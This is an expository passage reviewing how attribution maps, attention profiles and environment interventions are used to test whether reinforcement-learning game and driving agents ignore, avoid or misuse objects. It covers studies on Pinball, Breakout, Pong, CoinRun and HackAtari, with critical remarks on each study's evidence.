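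Lapuschkin and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the maps no longer highlighted the flippers after extensive training, which suggests that the agent learned to ignore them. However, the maps explain only the chosen action and use the version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions. As the example of the path and the enemy showed, such a map can miss an object that matters because it counts against another action. A more direct test would compute maps for the flipper actions in frames where the ball is falling towards the flippers.

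Lapuschkin and colleagues did not compare the agent with a policy that used the flippers well, so it is also unclear whether the agent missed a chance to score more. Its score was already above human level, and they call its strategy a rational choice for an agent trained only to score.

The policy is fragile because it depends on how much nudging the game tolerates. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the agent would do well only until an update prevented excessive nudging, and that a physical machine would tilt after a few strong movements. An agent that ignores the flippers would then have no other way to control the ball. The prediction is plausible, but they did not test it by lowering the tilt limit and letting the agent play.

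### A stalled game of Breakout

A Breakout agent in the same study is a better example of a missed opportunity. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and has to press "fire" to launch a new ball after losing one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that late in the game, if the agent lost a ball while the paddle was far from the centre, it did not launch another.

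Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed a sequence in which the agent moves the paddle right to intercept the ball and misses. Relevance on the paddle peaks about ten time steps before the game stalls, rises slightly again as the ball leaves the screen, and then falls to almost nothing. By then the paddle is half hidden at the edge of the screen and can't move any further, but the agent keeps choosing to move right. The next frame is therefore identical to the last, and the network makes the same choice again. The agent collects no more reward, even if it has balls in reserve. The researchers put this down to too little training on screens with few bricks left.

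This fault would not normally show in the score, because the agent picks a random action 10% of the time. With four actions to choose from, it presses "fire" by chance once every 40 decisions on average, and the game resumes. The stall appeared only when the researchers turned the random actions off. They could see it without a map, but the map helps locate the problem by showing that the network loses track of the paddle just when the agent gets stuck.

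### Clustering maps to find strategies

Reading maps one by one is slow, and a person may overlook a strategy that appears in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps automatically so that a researcher can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image or frame.
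2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if map i is among the nearest neighbours of map j or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.
4. Form the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total weight.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L and look for a sudden jump between one and the next when they are sorted by size.

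L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of maps. If there are four maps, with the first two joined by a link of weight 1 and the last two joined the same way, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group.

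SpRAy proved most useful on photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older type of image classifier with a deep network that recognised horses almost equally well (average precision was 80.5% for the older model and 81.6% for the network). SpRAy found four groups among the older model's maps of horse pictures. The relevance was on horses and riders in one group, on hurdles in another, and in the other two on a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The model had used the tag as a shortcut and largely neglected the horses. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

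SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut that the researchers had missed when inspecting the deep network's maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain strips added at the edges to make the pictures square. Filling the strips with random noise made the network much less confident in the aeroplane label.

For the Pinball agent, SpRAy recovered stages that the researchers had already seen. In a recording of about 95 seconds, the agent spent roughly 30% of the time working towards the pipe at the top right. It spent about half the time at the pipe on the left, which gave two further groups of maps, one with the ball high and one with it low. The loop eventually ended when the ball bounced away and the agent had to regain control of it. Clustering the game frames instead of the maps produced many small groups, because frames also differ in details that don't affect the agent's choice.

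SpRAy is limited as a way to detect avoidance because it groups maps by where the relevance is, and an object that never has relevance cannot create a group. The flippers did not appear in any of the Pinball groups, so a person had to notice that they were missing. SpRAy would be more helpful with an agent that ignores an object only in some situations, since the maps from those situations could form their own group.

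### Measuring how much relevance an object gets

Another way to go beyond single maps is to add up the relevance on each object. To follow Breakout agents through training, Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated

r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object that covers 1% of the frame and has 5% of the relevance gets r = 5. Researchers trained six agents, saved each network 200 times during training, and gave all the saved networks the same frames. The ball gained relevance first, then the paddle. After about 40 rounds of training, relevance began to rise for the tunnels that skilled players dig through the side of the wall so the ball can bounce above the bricks.

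A smaller network quickly learned to respond to the ball and the paddle, but the tunnels never became relevant to it. It played below human level and returned the ball only about three times out of four. The larger networks gained a lot from tunnels, but this one may have lost the ball too often to carry out the strategy, and it may never have had enough experience of tunnels to learn what they are worth.

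When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, the tunnels got no attribution, even for the agents that dug them. A researcher with only the gradient maps could have concluded that these agents ignored the tunnels.

### Attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues, in the paper on attention trajectories that they first released in November 2025 and later revised, turned this kind of measurement into a general method. Their attention profile gives each object a share of the attribution, averaged over many frames. For an object o, they calculate

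h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × Rₖₒ(x)

Here x runs over N frames, usually 50, and k runs over neurons in the network's last hidden layer. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and Rₖₒ(x) is the part of that neuron's own relevance that LRP traces back to the pixels of object o. To save time and reduce noise, the calculation includes only the most relevant neurons, enough to cover 90% of the total relevance.

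Suppose that in one frame three neurons have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. The first two cover 90% of the total, so the third is dropped. Suppose also that 80% of the first neuron's relevance traces back to the ball and 20% to the bricks, while for the second neuron the split is 10% and 90%. The ball then gets 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 5.1 and the bricks get 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.9, which are shares of 57% and 43%.

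These shares cover only the objects the researcher has listed, so the profile cannot show that the agent ignores an object missing from the list. The shares also do not show whether the agent approaches an object or avoids it, since both can require a lot of attention. Unlike the measure r, they do not correct for an object's size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was already much higher before any training.

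They use five safeguards against reading too much into the maps:

1. They compare numbers for whole objects instead of judging heatmaps by eye.
2. They compare agents trained under different conditions on the same frames. A large or bright object may attract attribution in any network, but this cannot explain a difference between two networks that receive identical pictures.
3. They check whether differences in attention go with differences in behaviour.
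4. They follow each agent through training with a fixed set of frames, so any change in its profile must come from the network.
5. They repeat the main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation.

The third safeguard responds to the objection, discussed in the next section, that researchers rarely test what they read into maps.

### Bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues first compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn to predict returns and train repeatedly on a large store of past experience called a replay buffer. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly and learn from recent experience. The researchers trained ten agents with each algorithm on each game, all with the same network design.

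In Breakout, all the agents first shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, and did so before their scores improved. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later turned back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

To find out whether this mattered, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

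Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

A fall from 400 points to 20, for example, gives a Δr of −0.95. With recoloured bricks, Δr was close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, so these agents failed almost completely. For A2C and PPO it stayed around 0. Changing the score display and the wall colour altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any agent.

This is some of the best evidence that attention profiles can show problems that scores don't. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400 points, so their scores gave no sign that one of them would collapse. DQN scored only about 200, so its score already distinguished it from the others. The profile also predicted which change would cause the failure. The other attribution methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks, although SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and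 PPO than the other methods did.

The algorithms also had distinct profiles in the other games. Beylier and colleagues used a statistic, R, that is 0 when agents trained with different algorithms are as similar as agents trained with the same one, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest their test could produce, because it compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones.

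The replay buffer explains part of the difference. When the researchers varied the number of stored experiences from 100 to a million, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, while scoring about the same. The researchers attribute this to large buffers letting an agent train many times on rare but informative arrangements of bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else probably contributes there. Each result comes from only three agents.

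The bricks are not a case of avoidance. DQN and QR-DQN depended too much on the bricks' appearance. The A2C and PPO agents coped with a new colour, but this doesn't show that they ignored the bricks entirely, because recolouring leaves every brick in place. The score display is closer to an ignored object, since it received little attention and changing it made no difference. Ignoring it is harmless, as it is in Pac-Man.

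### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues then kept the algorithm fixed and varied the reward. They built three versions of Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In all three, the agent gains a point when ball B1 gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses B1 itself. The versions differ in what they do with a second ball, B2:

| Version | Is there a second ball? | Reward for B2 | Ball with most attention after training |
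|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Pong | No | – | B1 |
| Distractor Pong | Yes | None | B1 |
| Dual Pong | Yes | +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss | B2 |

At the start of each round, the balls move towards the same side but in opposite vertical directions, so the agent often has to choose between them. The researchers trained 50 agents on each version. The profiles from Distractor Pong and Dual Pong were almost completely separate, with R = 0.97. When they trained new agents with the balls' colours swapped, attention still followed the reward rather than the colour.

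To check behaviour, they ran 20 trained agents from each version through 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had more of their attention.

In Dual Pong, the agents therefore tended to leave B1 alone, although missing it lost them a point. This is avoidance, but not necessarily a missed opportunity. If an agent can reach only one ball, going for B2 gains one point and loses one for missing B1, for a net of 0. Going for B1 loses one point for missing B2 and gains one only if the opponent then fails to return B1, for a net of 0 at best and −1 otherwise. The opponent is programmed to follow B1, so it will often return it. In this exchange alone, going for B2 is at least as good as going for B1.

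Distractor Pong shows the reverse of avoidance. The agents continued to give B2 some attention and sometimes went for it in the trials, although it never earned them anything. Whenever an agent chose B2 over B1, it gave up a point. Beylier and colleagues see this as an unintended strategy that an attention profile can help to detect, but a researcher who looked only for neglected objects would miss it.

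Another Pong experiment suggests that profiles depend on a task's demands as well as its appearance. When the ball moved faster but the paddles did not, agents attended more to their own paddle, presumably because they had less room for error. Each frame still contained the same objects at the same size, so the objects' appearance cannot explain the change. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because each condition had just three agents.

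### Buttons that the agent reaches without looking

The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the agent has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour shown on a display. It receives images of the scene and proprioception, which is the position and movement of its joints. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents on this task and found that the agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision.

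Since the buttons never moved, the agents could learn where each one was and reach it without looking at it, so they only needed to look at the display. To test this explanation, the researchers trained other agents in a version where the buttons shifted at random by 10 cm. After 50 million steps of training, these agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009).

Beylier and colleagues call their test paired, but the two groups were made up of different agents, ten in each. The effect size and p-value they report fit an ordinary comparison of two independent groups, so the result seems sound. With gradients instead of LRP, the buttons again received more attention on average in the moving version, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

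A bigger problem is that the agents with moving buttons did very badly, averaging −4.5 (standard deviation 12.0) compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons. The extra attention therefore does not show that they had learned to find the buttons by sight. It may instead reflect how they responded to a task most had not mastered.

The researchers conclude that the agents with fixed buttons may have overfitted to proprioception. Moving the buttons and checking whether these agents still reach for the old positions would test this directly, but the researchers do not report doing so. Until someone runs that test, the profile is a reason to expect these agents to fail when the buttons move, but it does not establish that they would.

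If the explanation is right, the agents pressed the buttons successfully while ignoring the sight of them. This did no harm as long as the buttons stayed in place, because looking at them would have added nothing. Like the Pinball agent's neglect of the flippers, it would hurt performance only if the environment changed.

The same method gave a different result in a second task, in which the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. While the agents were learning to reach the joystick, attention to proprioception increased. Once they could reach it and most of the reward depended on where the car ended up, attention shifted to vision. An agent may therefore ignore an object early in training only because it has not yet reached the stage where the object matters.

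### Rewards and routes in simulated driving

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, asked whether the design of a reward affects attention in a more realistic setting. They studied three simulated driving agents with the same type of network and the same training data from real traffic. The "basic" reward only penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The "minimal" reward added an incentive to make progress along a planned route. The "complete" reward also covered comfort, speeding and near-collisions. Its penalty for near-collisions was

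−0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

where TTC is the estimated time to a collision in seconds. The penalty begins when this time falls below 1.5 seconds and grows as it approaches zero.

| Reward | Accuracy in the full evaluation | Attention to the route | Attention to the road | Scenarios analysed | Scenarios that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | 63.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 33.5% | 42.7% | 50 | 0 |
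| Complete | 97.4% | 16.4% | 52.1% | 50 | 8 |

The accuracies are nearly identical, but attention to the route varies by a factor of almost five. The agent with no reward for following the route gave it the least attention and relied more on the shape of the road. Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that developers could use such measurements to check whether a reward works as intended.

The evidence for this is weaker than it may appear from the table. The attention figures come from one agent for each reward, and the basic agent's figure comes from only three scenarios, two of which ended in a crash. The agents also had similar accuracies, but the drives that the researchers analysed differed. On the same 50 scenarios, the complete agent stopped early eight times because it collided or left the road, and the minimal agent never did. Each agent's driving determined what it encountered,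 so part of the difference in attention could reflect different situations.

These figures are also attention weights, not attributions. Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that rewards shape attention, not that attention explains what the agents do.

The basic agent also gave the route about twice an even share of its attention, so it did not ignore it. The network receives the scene as 280 pieces of information, and only 10 of them describe the route, so an even share would be 3.6%. Even if the agent had ignored the route completely, it would not have missed an opportunity under its own reward, which included nothing for following the route. This would have been a problem only for someone who wanted the car to arrive at a particular place.

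Other vehicles are a better example of objects that an agent steers around. In the 31 scenarios where the risk of collision varied enough to measure, the complete agent tended to give other vehicles more attention as the risk rose, with an average correlation of 0.29 within a drive. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the researchers pooled the moments from all the drives, because some drives had almost constant risk and others differed in overall levels of risk and attention. An attention profile that averages over many frames could similarly miss an object that matters only at moments of danger.

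The researchers also report that the near-collision penalty made the complete agent give other vehicles more attention when there was no danger. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, it gave them an average of 151% more attention during calm periods than the minimal agent did. This average excludes the other ten scenarios, where the difference was absent or reversed. Over all 50 scenarios, the gap was much smaller, with other vehicles receiving 5.6% of the complete agent's attention and 4.2% of the minimal agent's.

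These shares are low for objects that a driver has to avoid hitting. Other vehicles account for 40 of the 280 pieces of information, so an even share would be 14%. In the 16 scenarios where the complete agent responded most strongly to risk, its attention to other vehicles rose from 3.9% when the risk was low to 6.8% when it was high, still less than half an even share. A fixed cut-off could therefore have classified these vehicles as "ignored" even though the agent was responding to them.

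## The case for changing the environment: maps only suggest hypotheses

The attention profiles in Breakout became convincing when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and two kinds of agent failed. Critics of attribution maps think a map gives researchers a hypothesis, which they can confirm only with an intervention test like this one, where they change one thing in the environment and measure what the agent then does.

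### How often researchers tested their maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how earlier researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on the maps, spread across 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment.

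Several of the untested claims were that an agent ignored something. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that a Pong agent attended to very little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. Another group wrote that an agent crossing a road in Freeway "correctly ignores" a line of distant cars. If so, the agent should act the same way when those cars are removed, but the survey records no experiment that checked this.

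Simple checks can add a lot, as the three tested claims show. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its usual moves. They also turned a triangular formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the far left, although it could no longer clear the ships that way. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent, which controls a submarine, had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play several games and found that it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

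Atrey and colleagues also worried about claims that no experiment could refute. For example, one paper reported that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. It is hard to say what behavior would disprove this.

### Turning a map into a test

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating them in a fixed form:

{objects X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

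For a Breakout agent whose maps highlight a gap in the wall, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. The claim predicts that if the tunnel is moved, the agent will aim the ball at its new position.

A perturbation map is made by changing only the pixels of a frame. A blurred circle or a grey patch creates a picture that the game could never produce, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to a real one. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and had the game render the new frame. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object.

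Even a change to the game can mislead if it alters too much. Moving the player to test whether the agent avoids one enemy also changes the player's distance from every other enemy, wall and reward. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving only the enemy is a better test because it leaves those other distances unchanged.

An intervention can separate the three explanations for a coin that an agent never picks up:

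| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the coin | Move the coin while keeping it in view | The agent acts as before |
| The agent steers around the coin | Move or remove the coin | The agent's path changes |
| The agent never reaches the coin | Start the agent beside the coin | Training gives no firm prediction |

In symbols, an agent ignores the coin if

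P(action | do(coin at x)) = P(action | do(coin at x′))

for all positions x and x′ in view. Here "do" means that the researcher put the coin there and left everything else alone. The distinction matters because in ordinary play a coin's position may always go together with something else, such as a wall. One unchanged path proves little, since the agent may have had no other way to go, so the test needs many positions.

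### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tried their method on agents trained with A2C. They computed gradient maps, perturbation maps and object maps. Object maps measure the effect of removing one object from the picture.

They first took a Breakout frame where the saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel and slid the wall of bricks sideways. The tunnel stayed intact, so an agent that aims at tunnels should have produced a similar map around its new position. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in other frames they mirrored the scene. The original saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel in these cases either.

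This is evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The experiment also measured how the map changed, not where the agent hit the ball. Counting how often the ball went through the shifted tunnel would have tested the behaviour directly. The same doubt applies to Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding that tunnels gain relevance during training, because relevance in a fixed set of frames may depend on where the tunnels are in those frames.

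The other two experiments used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages and avoid enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of each change and recorded the first 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died early. The size of the drop depended on the change, but the saliency of the score hardly varied.

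So the maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but not which changes would do the most damage. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the change in saliency explained at most about 7% of the variation in the change in reward. Atrey and colleagues write that the correlation was insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but their results show it was significant for all but one. This discrepancy makes little difference to their argument because the correlations are weak either way.

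The last experiment is about avoidance. Enemies near the player seemed to have higher saliency, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and dodge them. Atrey and colleagues recorded five enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames. In the object maps, saliency rose as one enemy approached (correlation −0.28), fell as another approached (+0.12), and had no significant relation to distance for the other three. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, they found no significant effect on saliency for any of the five.

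Perturbation maps supported the hypothesis more than Atrey and colleagues suggest. During ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, the relation remained for the enemy that was most often salient, and so provided the most data, but was not significant for the other four.

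These results show that an enemy's saliency is a poor measure of its distance from the agent. The agent may still avoid enemies, since an agent that kept track of every enemy all the time could produce the same maps. To test avoidance, a researcher would put an enemy in the agent's path and record whether the agent turned back.

### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates a new level each time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

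The researchers then put the coin at random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, running to the right and collecting the coin always earned the same return, so the agent's scores on those levels could not show which of the two it had learned. In the new levels, the agent clearly missed coins that it could have collected.

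Langosco and colleagues think this requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a substitute goal that correlates with the real one in training but not afterwards. Neither condition is unusual, and an agent is more likely to learn the substitute if it is simpler or gives more frequent feedback than the real goal.

An agent can miss the coin because it has the wrong goal or because it gets stuck, so the researchers wanted a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compared p_agt(τ), the probability of a path τ for agents that pursue some goal, averaged over possible goals, with p_dev(τ), its probability for policies that pursue no particular goal. Low reward with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) indicates a wrong goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked competently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed,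 while a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Measuring neglect of the coin also requires a baseline, because an agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference is about a twelfth of the levels in which the baseline agent missed the coin, and the paper suggests that it may come entirely from the standard agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues computed a baseline by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a slight influence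 on them.

The neglect is easy to prevent once someone knows about it. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ran past the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

The fix was harder in a maze game with cheese as the reward. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

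A third game produced a milder kind of avoidance. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. This detour reduced its discounted return. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory and left chests unopened.

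### What a map of the coin leaves open

Langosco and colleagues also computed gradient maps for the CoinRun agent's value function. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. A reader who saw the coin highlighted might reasonably conclude that the agent valued it.

The researchers checked by comparing the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but on average the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This rules out the natural reading of the map, that the agent expects more reward when it sees a coin. The coin might still raise the estimate in some frames and lower it in others, which the average would hide.

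A correct reading of the value function would not have predicted the agent's behavior. The value was highest just to the left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. If the agent had been heading for the highest-value position, it would have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The value function had learned to assign high value to positions near the wall, the policy had learned to move right, and neither had learned the goal of getting the coin. A later section covers what researchers found inside networks trained on CoinRun and on mazes.

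### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun and Pong to argue that maps are "not enough" to detect such faults and that researchers need variations of the environment. In Pong, the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can return the ball by following the opponent's paddle.

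Maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues say this misleads observers into thinking the agent has understood the game, because a map shows that an object is important but not why.

A made-up agent shows how this can happen. Let b, o and m be the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle, from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 100 at the top. The agent moves up when S is positive and down when it is negative:

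S = 0.2b + 0.8o − m

In a normal game, with the ball and the opponent both at 80 and the agent at 50, S is 30 and the agent correctly moves up. If the opponent stays at 20 instead, S is −18 and the agent moves down, away from the ball. All three objects affect S, so a faithful map highlights all three in both cases.

Delfosse and colleagues didn't have the game's source code, so to run this test on real agents, they overwrote parts of the game's memory while it was running. Pong stores the opponent's height in two memory cells but resets one of them at every step, so only changes to the other have an effect. In their "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it back.

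Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. PPO agents averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, compared with −20.1 for random play. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1. The ball therefore gives an agent all the information it needs, but the original agents had not learned to use it properly.

The fall in score fits the shortcut well, and earlier work cited by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents also missed the ball when the opponent was hidden. But both changes create scenes that the agent rarely or never saw in training, and it might play badly in unfamiliar scenes for other reasons. The scores also don't show that the agents ignored the ball completely, since they still won about eight points a game, while random play wins about one. A sharper test would keep the ball's path the same and place the opponent at different heights.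 If the agent's paddle followed the opponent's, there would be little doubt that the agent was using the shortcut.

The claim that a map cannot reveal the shortcut is also too strong. In the made-up example, a map that measured the effect of each object's height would give the opponent four times the weight of the ball. Even a less precise map would show that the opponent's paddle matters while the ball is moving toward the agent, which is a reason to move that paddle and see how the agent responds. The map misleads when an observer accepts a harmless explanation without testing it.

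### Making the games easier

*HackAtari* began with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used it for a much larger test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Most of the variations simplify the game. An agent that fails at a harder game may just lack the skill, but this is a less plausible explanation when an agent fails at an easier one.

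Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training. To check that the changes were simplifications, they recruited people online to test one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The analysis included 128 people.

The researchers measured the change in performance relative to random play:

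change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and M′ are the player's scores on the original game and the variation, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO agents' scores fell from 18 to −15, a change of −85%, while people's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a change of +55%.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did worse. The table gives some of the results.

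| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
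| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The paper's title refers to how well players adapt, not how well they play. Against the lazy Pong opponent, people still lost heavily and scored only about three points more than PPO. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, IMPALA scored over seven times as much as people did. Some changes helped the agents. In one variation of Asterix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, although random play's score also rose about ninefold, so points were easier to get.

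The comparison with people has two further weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Neither weakness explains why an agent that has crossed a busy road thousands of times struggles to cross one where the cars have stopped.

A fall in score can have several causes, and only some involve avoidance. The Breakout result shows that PPO depends on the colours of the paddle and ball rather than ignoring them. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels cope much better with new colours, but most changes to the gameplay still lower their scores. The most robust of these agents, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

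Kangaroo and Seaquest come closest to showing learned avoidance. In Kangaroo, the player, a mother kangaroo, can score by punching enemies, collecting fruit or reaching her joey. Removing the monkeys takes away one source of points, so we would expect scores to fall somewhat. But people scored five times as much without the monkeys, while PPO and IMPALA scored nothing. Blüml and colleagues describe Kangaroo agents as putting fighting ahead of rescue. People also scored over 12,000 in Seaquest with no enemies to shoot, so that game offers plenty of other points that these agents did not collect.

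The 2024 experiments complicate this interpretation for Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents without monkeys or coconuts from the start, and these agents still scored 0, although people averaged 12,200 in that version. Fights cannot have drawn these agents away from the joey, because there was nothing to fight. More likely, the agents never reached a reward while exploring and so had nothing to learn from. An intervention test can show that an agent leaves a reward alone, but finding out why requires comparing training conditions.

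### Choosing what to change

Defenders of maps can still point out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues do, that nobody can test everything. Ten objects that can each be in one of 20 places have about ten trillion arrangements. The tests by Blüml and colleagues took around 18,000 games, but the collection averages only about seven variations per title. Somebody had to think of each variation and find the right cells in the game's memory.

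A map can narrow the search, as it did for the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and the recoloured bricks in Breakout. Atrey and colleagues call maps an exploratory tool and object only to treating them as explanations. They also point out that a researcher can discard some hypotheses before changing the environment. For example, if an enemy's saliency does not vary with its distance in ordinary play, a causal link between the two is unlikely.

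Maps, however, are a better guide to what to test for some faults than for others. They can draw attention to an ignored object, such as the flippers in Pinball. But in CoinRun and Pong, the maps highlighted the coin and the ball, just as they would for an agent that had learned the intended task. Someone using the maps to look for neglected objects would have ruled out the coin and the ball.

The training environment is a better place to look for hypotheses about faults of this kind. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the opponent's paddle always followed the ball. A researcher can find such pairs without computing a map, by listing what occurs together in training, and then design levels that separate them.

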